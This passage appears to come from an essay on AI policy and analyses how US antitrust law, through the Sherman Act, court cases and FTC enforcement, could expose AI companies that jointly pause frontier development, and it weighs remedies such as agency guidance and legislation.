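If companies tried to arrange a pause themselves, they would face section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that these include agreements to restrict output, and that a joint pause resembles one because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

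The provisions that make a pause reliable also make it legally riskier. A prosecutor or private plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement, and duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties for leaving would help prove both the agreement and its terms. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, but it also gives its rivals no assurance.

A shared auditor might not avoid the antitrust problem, since one developer's failed test would still stop its competitors. An assurance contract's threshold could add to the risk. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. Apple had kept the publishers informed of how many others had signed. A contract that takes effect only when five developers have signed would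 give them the same information and show that each had relied on the others.

Even making a conditional offer can be risky under US competition law. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts on a public call how its prices would depend on what its only major rival did. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. A company offering to pause AI development has a very different purpose, but it would also be telling competitors what it will do if they cooperate.

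Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, since the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. Even so, companies might refuse to join a pause because they could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages they had caused.

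There is also good reason to be suspicious when the leading developer calls for a pause, which can protect its market share as well as the public. Outsiders may not be able to tell which the developer had in mind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace.

The September lawsuit over the alleged agreement to slow down will test some of these questions, if it gets far enough. The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies' endorsements amounted to an agreement. Similar conduct by competitors is not enough alone, because each may have decided separately. This may be a reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their perplexity scores separately, and for Kaplan to describe Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt individually.

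Felstead proposes two remedies. One is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC on when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. By June, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. But guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue.

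Encouragement from the White House offers little protection either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Congress can grant immunity, and has done so for particular purposes. In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers that coordinated during the pandemic a defence against competition claims, though the aim was to increase supply, not restrict it.

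The other remedy, which Felstead considers the cleanest but the least likely in the near term, is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei wants in legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve itself. The companies can lobby Congress together for a pause, even though they could not safely agree on one among themselves. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint requests for legislation, even when the law would reduce competition.
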